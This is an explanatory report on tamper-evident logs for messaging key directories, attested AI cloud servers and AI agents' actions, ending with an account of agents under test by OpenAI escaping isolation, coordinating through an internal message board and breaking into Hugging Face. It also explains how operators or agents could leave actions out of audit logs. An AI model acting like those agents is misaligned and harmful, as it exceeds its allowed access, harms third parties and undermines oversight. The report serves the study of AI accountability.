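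Other users make the server much more likely to be caught. Suppose 1,000 people each make one request and only Bob has the false version. The server has to send the false version to him and the true one to the other 999. The best it can do is give each request a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the false version, which leaves it about a 1 in 2,700 chance of sending everyone the right version (0.001 × 0.999^999). But if Bob were the only person who ever made anonymous requests, the server could always send the false version and he would never notice.

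The request must not contain anything that identifies him. McMillion rules out cookies and login tokens, and also the size of the last tree the phone received, since the two versions of the tree may differ in size. The phone also shouldn't send the anonymous request just before or after a normal one, because the server could match them by time. A server could refuse all anonymous requests, but persistent refusals should make users suspicious.

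McMillion suggests that services with auditors could offer these extra checks as an optional mode for users who want to make sure the auditors aren't colluding with the operator. Neither Yen nor Trail of Bits describes such a mode in Signal. Signal's lookups don't identify the user's account, which would make such a mode easier to build.

### Who chooses the auditors

Some privacy-conscious users have objected that Signal chose the auditors itself, whereas anyone can download and check WhatsApp's proofs. The objection is partly right. Anyone can read the code of Signal's reference auditor, but the program needs a certificate that identifies it to Signal's server before it can connect to the live log, so an outsider presumably can't follow the log without Signal's permission.

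But the list of auditors whose signatures count can't be open to everyone, because an operator could then set up a hundred auditors of its own and outvote the honest ones. Signal could keep its fixed list and also publish the proofs, so that universities or rival companies could check the log without a vote.

Yen says that users who don't want to rely on Signal or its auditors can switch off automatic verification and compare safety numbers. This works well for two careful people, even if they know each other only by username. It doesn't help most users, who rarely complete the comparison. Someone who distrusts the auditors might do better to leave the feature on and compare safety numbers as well, since the automatic check of their own entry takes them no effort.

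Both kinds of check depend on the app, and Signal, like Apple, could in principle send one user an altered version. McMillion added a section on this problem between the June and November drafts, noting that an altered app could also replace the auditors' public keys with the operator's own. McMillion proposes binary transparency, in which a device installs a new version of an app only if that version is already in a public append-only log. The operator then can't give Bob a special version without leaving a public record of it. If the code is also open and other people can rebuild the same app from it, they can check what each recorded version does.

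## Public logs of the software that runs AI services

WhatsApp's web version is an early, simple example of binary transparency. A website can send each visitor different code at every visit, so in 2022 Meta released Code Verify, a browser extension that checks the code WhatsApp sends. WhatsApp gives Cloudflare a hash of its current web code, and the extension compares that with a hash of the code the browser has received. If WhatsApp sends one user altered code, the hashes differ and the extension shows a warning.

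Code Verify protects only people who install it, and they can ignore its warnings. It also checks only code that reaches the user's computer, whereas an AI service does most of its work on the company's servers. Apple, Meta and Google have since built AI services that log which programs their servers may run. These are the closest working examples of AI companies keeping logs of their own systems that others can check.

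### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

End-to-end encryption can't hide a request from an AI service's servers, because the model has to read the request to answer it. The company may promise not to keep the data, but Apple points out that researchers generally can't verify such a promise, and that a software update could accidentally start recording user data. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to try to make the promise verifiable. It handles requests too demanding for the phone's own AI models.

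Apple records a hash of every software release for these servers in a public append-only log similar to the one behind Contact Key Verification. Before sending a request, a phone requires proof that the server is running a listed release. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that have given this proof can read it.

Apple also publishes the releases. Researchers can hash a release, confirm that it matches the log and study what the program does. They can therefore audit the content behind the log entries, which a key directory's auditors can't do. Apple provides some of the source code and a simulated server that runs on a Mac. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws.

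In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs larger models built with Google's Gemini technology. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, phones still accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple will publish all the programs for inspection. A second append-only log lists every Google machine in the system. But Apple said it would phase in all the protections over the summer, so the service on Google's machines was at first less protected than the one on Apple's own.

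### Refusal makes logging compulsory

An operator can normally leave things out of a log that it writes itself. If Apple only published a list of its server software, an engineer could run an unlisted version that copied users' requests, and nobody reading the list would know. With Private Cloud Compute, an unlisted version can't read what phones send. The engineer would have to list the program first, which would leave permanent evidence. As long as the phones' check works, the log therefore contains every program that has read users' requests.

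The timing of the check is essential. The phone checks first and sends data afterwards, whereas WhatsApp's app uses a contact's key before checking it. (Whether a bank or website could refuse an agent's unlogged actions in the same way is a separate question.)

The phone checks only whether a program is on the list, not whether it is safe. Because the phone rejects unlisted programs, a company has to leave evidence of what it runs, but somebody still has to examine that evidence. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a release to publish it, so a malicious release could run for almost three months while outsiders could see only its hash.

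As with a key directory, the check also fails if the company alters the app that runs it.

### How a server proves what it is running

A dishonest server could run one program and send the phone the hash of another. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this by having a chip in the server, not the program itself, report what is running.

WhatsApp, for example, uses a system called Private Processing for AI features such as summaries of unread messages and, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, for private conversations with Meta's AI. The programs run in a protected part of the server, and the processor encrypts that part's memory so that the rest of the machine can't read it. The processor, made by AMD, contains a small security chip with its own secret key. When the protected part starts, this chip hashes the software being loaded.

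Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes what happens when a phone connects. The phone sends a random number. The server makes a new pair of encryption keys, and the security chip signs a report containing the software's hash, the new public key and the random number. The phone verifies the chip's signature with an AMD key built into the app. It then checks that Cloudflare has signed the software's hash and that the approval hasn't expired or been withdrawn. If every check passes, the phone encrypts its request with the new key. Otherwise it closes the connection without sending any user data.

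The random number stops a server from reusing an old report. Including the new public key stops someone outside the protected area from attaching a genuine report to their own key.

A phone connects directly to only one of these servers, which then checks the servers behind it, including those that run the models. A mistake in the first server's checks could therefore expose data even if the phone did everything correctly. Apple's system uses a similar chain of checks.

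### If the hardware fails

The scheme depends on the secret key inside the chip staying secret. Someone who extracts it can run any program and sign a report that names an approved one. The phone will accept the report and send its data. The program that read the data was never in the log, so the log remains consistent and no audit of it can detect the attack.

Meta hired two security firms to review Private Processing before launch, and both raised this risk. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, found that the phone's check didn't tie a report to Meta's own machines. An attacker might therefore have succeeded with a key extracted from an AMD processor elsewhere, if they could also redirect users' requests. According to Meta's current paper, the company also logs the identities of approved machines, which should make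 this attack much harder.

In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) considered physical attacks on the chips improbable, because such attacks require access to the machine, special tools and considerable skill. But they wrote that the AMD and NVIDIA protections are "relatively recent and have imperfect track records".

Data can also leak while an approved program runs normally. The rest of the machine can't read protected memory, but it may be able to see which parts of that memory the program uses. Hess and colleagues warned that this pattern could reveal users' text as the program splits it into pieces for the model. They didn't attempt the attack, and Meta had not resolved the issue by the end of the review.

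Apple and Meta both limit the damage from a single compromised server by hiding who sent each request. An outside company relays the first connection and removes the user's network address, so an attacker can't easily direct a chosen person's requests to that server. If one server in 1,000 were compromised and each request went to a server at random, a person who made 20 requests would have about a 2% chance of reaching it at least once (1 − 0.999^20).

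Apple designs the chips in its own data centres, so in principle it could build one that signs false reports. An outside observer provides some protection by monitoring how Apple checks new servers. On Google's machines, Apple requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak user data if compromised.

### What the reviewers found in WhatsApp's checks

Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits reported 28 problems. Meta had fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four by the final review. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group reported 21, of which Meta fixed 16. Several of the problems show how a company could comply with a logging requirement and still escape scrutiny.

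Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored. The app checked that a program was in one of Cloudflare's logs but did not check which one. A Meta engineer could have entered a malicious program in a test log, and phones would have accepted it. Hess and colleagues rated this flaw high severity, and Meta fixed it.

Both teams found that approvals never expired, so an insider could have gone back to running an old release after researchers exposed a flaw in it. Approvals now last for weeks or months, depending on the type of file. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn files every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on that list expires after 24 hours.

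The server's own check of models and instructions also had a flaw. When Hess and colleagues altered one of these files, the check failed as it should have, but the main program started anyway. Meta fixed that as well.

A log auditor would have missed all of these flaws, because they could exist even if Cloudflare recorded and signed every entry correctly. Finding them required reading Meta's code and experimenting with its servers. The public has less access. Meta promises to release the programs to "eligible researchers", but at the time of the reviews nobody outside the company could rebuild them from public source code. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that users had to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts that aren't open source.

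### Who keeps the log

Apple keeps its own log, and its 2024 announcement mentions no outside witness. When Meta announced its service, *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) described a check against a third party's ledger. WhatsApp rejects any server whose software lacks Cloudflare's signature. Neither Meta nor Cloudflare has documented such a requirement for WhatsApp's key directory.

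Cloudflare's log is simpler than a key directory, though. Cloudflare numbers, dates and signs each entry, but no hashes link one entry to the next. Two researchers would therefore have to compare every entry to confirm that they have the same history, whereas with CONIKS's chained tree heads they could compare only the latest one. Hess and colleagues warned that Cloudflare and Meta could together rewrite the history, and recommended linking the entries. Meta replied that an attack would need both companies, and that later versions would rely less on trust in a third party. Meta's October 2026 paper still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party", without a Merkle tree.

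Google's Private AI Compute also has a public ledger, but Google's internal systems, rather than the user's phone, check what each server is running. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google publishes a hash of each application program before the program handles any traffic. The internal systems then give approved servers the use of a secret key, and phones send data only to servers that can use this key. The phone could not tell if Google let an unlisted program use the key.

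In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) judged that this design protects users well against a rogue employee, but not if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose their data. They considered that unavoidable, because the model has to work on readable data and Google makes the chips it runs on. Users therefore have to trust the chip maker, but it doesn't follow that Google has to make the decisive check itself, since WhatsApp's app checks the server's report and Cloudflare's signature on the phone. In November 2025 Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect this evidence.

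| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |
| What the phone requires | Proof that the server runs a listed release | A report signed by the chip, and Cloudflare's signature on the software's hash | Use of a key that Google controls |
| Who can examine the programs | Anyone, within 90 days of listing | Eligible researchers | Auditors working with Google |

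### A record of programs, not of actions

The logs hold hashes of software. Meta's also cover the models, their standing instructions (called system prompts), the approved machines and the list of withdrawn files. An entry shows that Meta approved a file at a certain time. The chip's report shows one phone that the server was running approved software when the phone connected. Neither the entry nor the report records what the user asked or how the model answered.

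The public logs deliberately leave out what people asked, because recording it would defeat the purpose of both systems. Apple deletes each request once it has sent the response, and its servers have no general-purpose logging. Meta allows only approved kinds of log message to leave the protected area.

Researchers also cannot work out a model's behaviour from its log entry. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private, so outsiders see only their hashes. Even someone who had the model would need to know the request to have any chance of reconstructing the answer.

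This limitation matters more as these services begin to act. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates an expansion of Apple's security guide to 7 July 2026 and records a table of contents that lists software for agents that call tools and carry on longer conversations. Apple's log can show which version of that software was approved, but not whether an agent called the right tool, because the software's hash is the same either way.

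WhatsApp's AI can already send information out of the protected area by searching the web. Its search queries go to Meta in readable form, without the user's identity, and then to a search company. Meta limits each request to five queries of 100 characters, partly in case hidden instructions in a text manipulate the model, but 500 characters is still enough for an address or a password. The same paper states elsewhere that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, which isn't true when web search is on.

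The user can see these queries in the app and can switch on a report that records them, along with the messages sent to the service, the answers and the proof of which software was running. This report is the closest thing in any of these systems to a log of an AI's actions, and the user keeps it, not the developer. But the signatures Meta lists for it cover the software and hardware, not the answer, so a user could edit the saved answer without invalidating any signature in the report.

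## Proposed logs of AI agents' actions, and who would run them

Several designs published in 2026 would record what an AI agent does as well as which software it runs. They use hashes, signatures and append-only lists, as key directories do. They differ mainly in who writes each entry, who stores the log and who can check it. If a company alone writes, stores and checks the log, it can omit or rewrite any entry.

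Two of the designs are individual drafts submitted to the IETF. Anyone may submit such a draft, and neither is an adopted standard. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives the log to an independent custodian, while *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) leaves it with the platform that issues the agents' identities. Such drafts are valid for at most six months, and these versions expire on 15 October and 27 November 2026, respectively.

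The other two designs exist as software. *halo-record* is an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that a vendor builds into its agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes an academic prototype that publishes fingerprints of its log on a blockchain.

Most of these people have a commercial interest in the subject. Emirdag works at VERIDIC, which publishes the record format the draft uses, and expects lenders and insurers to be the main customers for custody. Hood works at Nomotic and also wrote the wider protocol the log supports. Kuan used to work at the compliance company Vanta, according to brian_kuan's launch post, *Show HN*, and plans to fund his project by running a witness service.

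| Design | Who writes an entry | Who stores the log | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCITT profile (Emirdag) | The company that deploys the agent | An independent custodian | Auditors, regulators, insurers and counterparties with access |
| AGTP-LOG (Hood) | The platform that issues the agent's identity | The same platform | Anyone with the agent's identifier and the log's address |
| *halo-record* | The vendor's software | The vendor, with an optional outside witness | Anyone to whom the vendor gives the log |
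| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | The operator's software | The operator, with fingerprints on a blockchain | Anyone to whom the operator gives a record and its proof |

In all four, the company responsible for the agent, or its software, writes the entries. None relies on the counterparty to record what the agent did to it.

### A custodian for material actions

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF framework for signed statements. One party signs a statement, and a separate service adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt that others can check later. In Emirdag's version, the company that deploys the agent signs a record of each action. The log is run by a custodian, which must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour.

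The company has to record every "material action". An action is material if it does at least one of these things:

- moves money or financial instruments
- makes, changes or ends a contract
- reads, changes or sends legally protected data
- makes a decision that materially affects a person's rights or interests
- changes an outside system in a way that is hard to undo.

Emirdag also advises companies to treat any action with externally observable consequences as material, but this is a recommendation that each company would apply to itself. A company whose agent probed a stranger's server for weaknesses could argue that it had nothing to record, because the probe moved no money and changed nothing.

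Each record identifies the agent, its version and the company. It gives the type of action, the time, the outcome and the tools the agent called. It can also name the person or organisation the agent was acting for and list the agent's permissions. It stores each tool's inputs and outputs only as hashes. It also contains hashes of the agent's own input and output, and the company may add readable summaries of these. A hash of the model's reasoning is optional.

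An auditor who wants to know exactly what the agent was told to do therefore needs the original text from the company. The auditor can hash that text and compare the result with the record, but the hash is of little use if the company has deleted the text. Emirdag wants outsiders to be able to verify records without the operator's cooperation. On their own, outsiders can confirm that a record is intact, but not that a summary matches the original text.

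The hashes may also reveal more than intended. For payments and some other sensitive actions, the company must remove at least one field and keep a plain hash of the original value. Key directories mix in random bytes to stop people guessing such values, but Emirdag's format has no field for them. Someone who knows the six digits of a 16-digit card number that identify the bank has only about a billion possibilities to try, because the last digit is a checksum, and an ordinary computer can hash them all quickly.

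The records form a chain through this formula, in which ‖ means "followed by":

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time ‖ agent identifier)

The content hash is the hash of the record itself. The first record uses zeros in place of the previous chain hash. As in CONIKS's chain of tree heads, a change to an old record alters every later link. The custodian can check the order of the records without reading them, because the time and the agent's identifier also appear outside each record's main text.

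Emirdag claims that this chain gives the same structural guarantee as a Merkle inclusion proof, but the chain is much less efficient. To confirm that the first record still belongs to a chain of a million, without relying on the custodian's receipt, an auditor has to work through all 999,999 later records. A Merkle proof would need about 20 hashes.

### Four records and a witness

Suppose an agent handling an invoice pays the wrong account. In this simplified example, a two-digit number stands for each record's content hash, and the formula leaves out the time and the agent's identifier. Each link is calculated as in the CONIKS example (3 times the previous link, plus 7 times the new number, plus 1, keeping the last two digits), but the chain starts from 00.

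| Record | Action | Content | Chain hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the invoice | 14 | 99 |
| 2 | Looks up the supplier's account | 27 | 87 |
| 3 | Pays the wrong account | 66 | 24 |
| 4 | Emails a confirmation | 35 | 18 |

If the company only deletes the payment, the chain breaks, because the confirmation's hash depends on 24 but the record before it now has the hash 87. To repair the chain, the company renumbers the confirmation as record 3 and recomputes its hash: 261 + 245 + 1 = 507, which becomes 07. The chain is now 99, 87, 07, and it verifies. Signatures don't prevent this, because the company has the signing key and can sign the new record.

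Suppose an outside witness had stored two numbers after the confirmation: a count of 4 and a last hash of 18. The company can produce only three records, with a last hash of 07, so the witness can detect the deletion. The company could invent another record to bring the count back to 4, but with a real hash function, it couldn't find one that also brought the last hash back to 18. The witness doesn't need to see what the records contain.

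However, the company can delete anything it has recorded since the witness last stored its numbers, without the witness detecting it. If the witness last stored them after the account lookup, it has a count of 2 and a hash of 87, and both still fit the shortened chain.

Finally, suppose the company never records the payment. It writes three records, whose chain hashes are 99, 87 and 07. This is the same chain it produced earlier by deleting the payment, but this time the witness stores a count of 3 and a last hash of 07. Every check passes, and examining the log alone cannot reveal the payment.

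### What numbered records reveal

Emirdag's custodian is a stronger check than a witness because it receives every record, not just an occasional count and hash. Once the custodian has accepted the payment record, the company gains nothing by deleting its own copy. The custodian also rejects any record whose number doesn't follow the last one, so if a fault loses record 3 on its way there, the custodian detects the gap when record 4 arrives.

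An action that is never recorded gets no number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence. Emirdag lists suppression of evidence among the threats the design addresses, and argues that a gap or a timing anomaly would reveal it even if an attacker controlled the recording software. This is true only if the attacker drops records after they are numbered, and in the example the action is dropped before that. The draft also allows the custodian to number records as they arrive, in which case the numbers are consecutive whatever the company leaves out.

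The timing rules would let a company wait to see if anybody complained about a payment before deciding whether to record it. The company must submit a record within five minutes of capturing the action, but it supplies the capture time itself, and the rules set no limit on the delay between an action and its capture.

A whole agent could also be missing from the logs. Each agent has its own chain, under an identifier that the company assigns. If the company runs an agent without telling the custodian, that agent has no chain to check for gaps.

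Emirdag acknowledges two other limits. The guarantees do not hold if one organisation is both operator and custodian, and an operator and custodian that collude can invent, suppress or change evidence. A developer that kept its own agents' log in this format, without an outside custodian, would therefore gain little protection against suspicion.

### Who could be the witness

*halo-record* is promoted as "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit". According to the project's own documentation, an operator can delete a bad day's entries and re-seal the chain, so the claim is true only with an outside witness, which is optional. The witness receives a count and a hash, like the witness in the example. Anyone can run one, but customers have no reason to trust a witness that the vendor runs itself.

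*halo-record* also labels each record as coming either directly from a recorder inside the agent or from an existing log that the vendor imported. The label helps auditors because an imported log cannot be more complete than the system that produced it.

In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Kuan says vendors adopt the tool "because it closes deals" with customers who want evidence of what an agent did with their data. He also cites the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, after which investigators could recover only some of the agent's logs. He says most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

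Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain instead of a witness. Their software groups actions into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and publishes a fingerprint that also covers the previous batches. Two companies in a dispute can then check a record even if they didn't agree on a witness beforehand. They still need to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and the operator has to hand over the records and proofs.

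To test the design, the researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 actions at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last record, because no later record depended on it. Adding Merkle trees caught changes to the last record too, but only the published fingerprints exposed a split view. The researchers didn't compare the blockchain with an ordinary witness, which should also expose a split view if it kept the same fingerprints and both sides trusted it.

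*The Agent Record* (2026), another individual draft submitted to the IETF, also proposes logs that outside witnesses countersign. The logs would cover an agent's identity, history and stored memory, so that a business hiring the agent would not have to trust its operator's account of its past.

### The platform can still forge the log

Hood's log is part of AGTP, a proposed communication protocol for agents. A platform issues each agent a signed identity document, and a hash of that document becomes the agent's identifier. The platform stores its log in a Merkle tree, so outsiders can get short proofs that an entry is in the log and that earlier entries haven't been changed or removed.

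Hood claims that the audited party "cannot forge own trail". The platform signs every entry, and the agent doesn't have the platform's signing key. This protects against a misbehaving agent, provided that the agent can't break into the platform. An agent with access to its own signing key could lie much more easily. In *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), for example, signatures are optional and are made with the agent's own key.

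People who want to check an AI developer are auditing the company that runs the platform as well as the agent. Under AGTP-LOG, that company writes the entries, signs them and runs the log. Hood acknowledges that a compromised operator could invent agents, refuse valid entries, backdate others or show different logs to different people (a "split view"). A dishonest operator could do the same. Witnesses would help against split views, but the draft leaves the rules for them to a later version.

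Outsiders can't correct the log either, because only the platform may submit entries. If an agent damages someone's website, the website's owner can't add a record of it.

The log doesn't have to include agents' actions. The platform must be able to record five types of event: an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation. It may add other types, but a log limited to these five would comply. Such a log could show that an agent was active on Tuesday, but not that the agent paid the wrong supplier that day.

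One step also seems impossible as written. The log may accept an identity document only if the document's hash matches the agent's identifier. But the platform is supposed to compute the identifier after adding the log's receipt to the document, which changes the hash, and the log issues the receipt only after accepting the document. Leaving the receipt out of the hash would probably solve this.

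### What recording costs

The computing and storage needed to record actions are unlikely to deter a company. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulations, recording an action typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log without the protection. Recording one action in every hundred took about 30 milliseconds because that action completed a batch. At these rates, recording a million actions would take roughly six minutes of computing and half a gigabyte of storage.

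The blockchain fees depend on how often the company publishes. At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing after every 100 actions would cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With that interval, if an agent takes one action a second, the company could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of records. Publishing after every ten actions would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the fee on the cheaper network to about $23.

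In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured a slower system, PunkGo, on a desktop computer. Recording an action typically took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the system could handle about 400 actions a second. An inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries needed 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical because the software reloaded the whole tree for every new entry. Better software could fix that, and PunkGo's current speed is enough for one person's agents.

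### Actions that bypass the recorder

PunkGo has a different purpose from the other systems. It runs on the user's own computer, and Zhang argues that people have a right to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do there. With such a record, users would not have to rely on a company's log.

However, PunkGo guarantees a complete record only of the actions that an agent submits to it. The agent runs a command elsewhere and reports the result, and PunkGo checks the report's format but not its accuracy. If an agent deletes a file and doesn't report it, PunkGo does not log the deletion.

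PunkGo doesn't log refused requests either. When Zhang tested completeness with 20 actions, PunkGo recorded the 15 that its rules allowed and rejected the other five without logging them. Zhang suggests that a limit on each agent's activity deters repeated attempts, and that logging refusals could be an option. An investigator would probably want refusals logged, because forbidden attempts may be the first sign that an agent is misbehaving. Someone with full control of the computer can also stop PunkGo and rebuild its log, a threat that Zhang leaves to future work.

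Bindschaedler and colleagues claim less for their system. They state that completeness is not a goal, because the system can't record actions that never pass through it. They suggest hardware attestation as a partial remedy. The company would route its agents' tool calls through one program, called a gateway, and a chip would report which version of the gateway was running. Outsiders could then confirm that the company hadn't switched off the gateway's recorder, but they would still need some assurance that the agents couldn't bypass the gateway.

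### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an international statement of priorities for AI safety research. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes a principle of auditability and divides the work of meeting it between developers and deployers, the organisations that put agents to use.

Developers should build logs that capture an agent's inputs, its tool calls with their settings, and the results. The logs should also capture the agent's reasoning, including how it divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it found influenced its decisions. Users should be able to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts. Whoever runs a system that coordinates several agents should keep the agents' records coherent.

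The designs differ on whether to log an agent's reasoning. Emirdag's includes a hash of the reasoning as an option. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because it varies between models and may expose private or commercially sensitive information, and because model providers may forbid customers to record it. But a record of the plans an agent rejected could help an investigator work out whether it caused harm by mistake. Logging only a hash is a reasonable compromise, provided that the company also keeps the text.

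Bengio and colleagues want "authorised parties" to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions, but in their guidance on auditability they don't ask anyone outside the company to hold the log or a fingerprint of it. When a developer deploys its own agent, both sets of duties fall to the same company. As the invoice example shows, that company could recompute a hash chain at any time.

### What EU law requires

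The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. It doesn't class an agent as high-risk just because the agent acts on its own, so the requirement usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent.

The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications or help companies monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the logs must at least record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

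Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep any logs under their control. The minimum period is six months, according to Zhang. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to BAUER GROUP's compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*. The logs therefore stay with the companies whose systems they describe, and none of the three articles requires an outside custodian or witness.

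These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

The amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, doesn't change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26. It lets the European Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for products covered by other EU law that gives equal protection. Systems on the market before the start date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

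Several of the log designers misread these rules. Hood writes that Article 12 requires "cryptographically verifiable provenance", but the article doesn't mention cryptography. Sharif writes that its second paragraph requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but it doesn't. Emirdag, who says the comparison is only illustrative, summarises the article as "tamper-resistant logging", although it doesn't mention tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues correctly say that the article requires automatic recording but not cryptographic protection. Sharif and Zhang give August 2026 as the start date, which was correct when they wrote.

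Bengio and colleagues claim more broadly that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. They quote the AI Act, the OECD's principles and two Chinese documents, but none of the quoted passages mentions tampering.

A company could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 12 with an ordinary log that it can edit. Pressure to do more may instead come from customers and insurers. Kuan told Help Net Security that insurers are starting to ask about tamper-evident logs, and that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires them.

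## OpenAI's records of its own agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study its records of those agents. The incident is therefore a good test of how much outsiders can learn from a developer's own log.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained internet access on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories.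 OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

OpenAI's systems had recorded warning signs well before that. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, but it resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. The company acknowledges that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Better logging wouldn't have made the response earlier, because staff had already looked at the records.

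### Seven questions and a date range

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. The two sides had agreed on seven questions:

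- Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them or meant to release them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions. All seven are about the agents and the test, and none is about OpenAI's own performance. The effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of its investigation were out of scope.

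OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. It chose the start date because agents first gained administrator access to the internal server that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. This left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for a general account of the scope and terms. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations, so the published version paraphrases some of the others. In a statement at the top, the investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except what they note in the text. If OpenAI had insisted on an important removal and the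 two sides couldn't agree on how to describe it, readers would have learned from this statement that something was missing.

The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they asked for data and waited for OpenAI's staff to collect it. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

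### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI supplied two kinds of record. One is transcripts, each containing the actions and written reasoning from one agent's run. The transcripts record much more detail than most proposed log formats for agents would. Emirdag's format, for example, would have kept only hashes of much of this content.

The other record was a copy of the main message board. About 1,200 agents wrote to each other there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling the files, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

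| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | Total transcripts | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more, and the copy of the message board | About 285 | About 30% of the attack activity |
| 5–6 August | Answers about how it had assembled the data | About 285 | The same |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of the message board activity |

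OpenAI's staff had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face, so the set reflected what they already knew to look for. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set, but said they could go ahead with the existing data if their report made the limits of that data clear. OpenAI chose that option because gathering everything would take much longer.

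The investigators then checked how complete their set of 285 transcripts was. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. To its credit, OpenAI reported this figure to the investigators and invited them back to study a fuller set.

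OpenAI selected the final set by a much simpler rule. It searched the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July and supplied those that mentioned the main message board. Outsiders can work out what a rule like this would miss, which they can't easily do when a company's staff decide what looks relevant.

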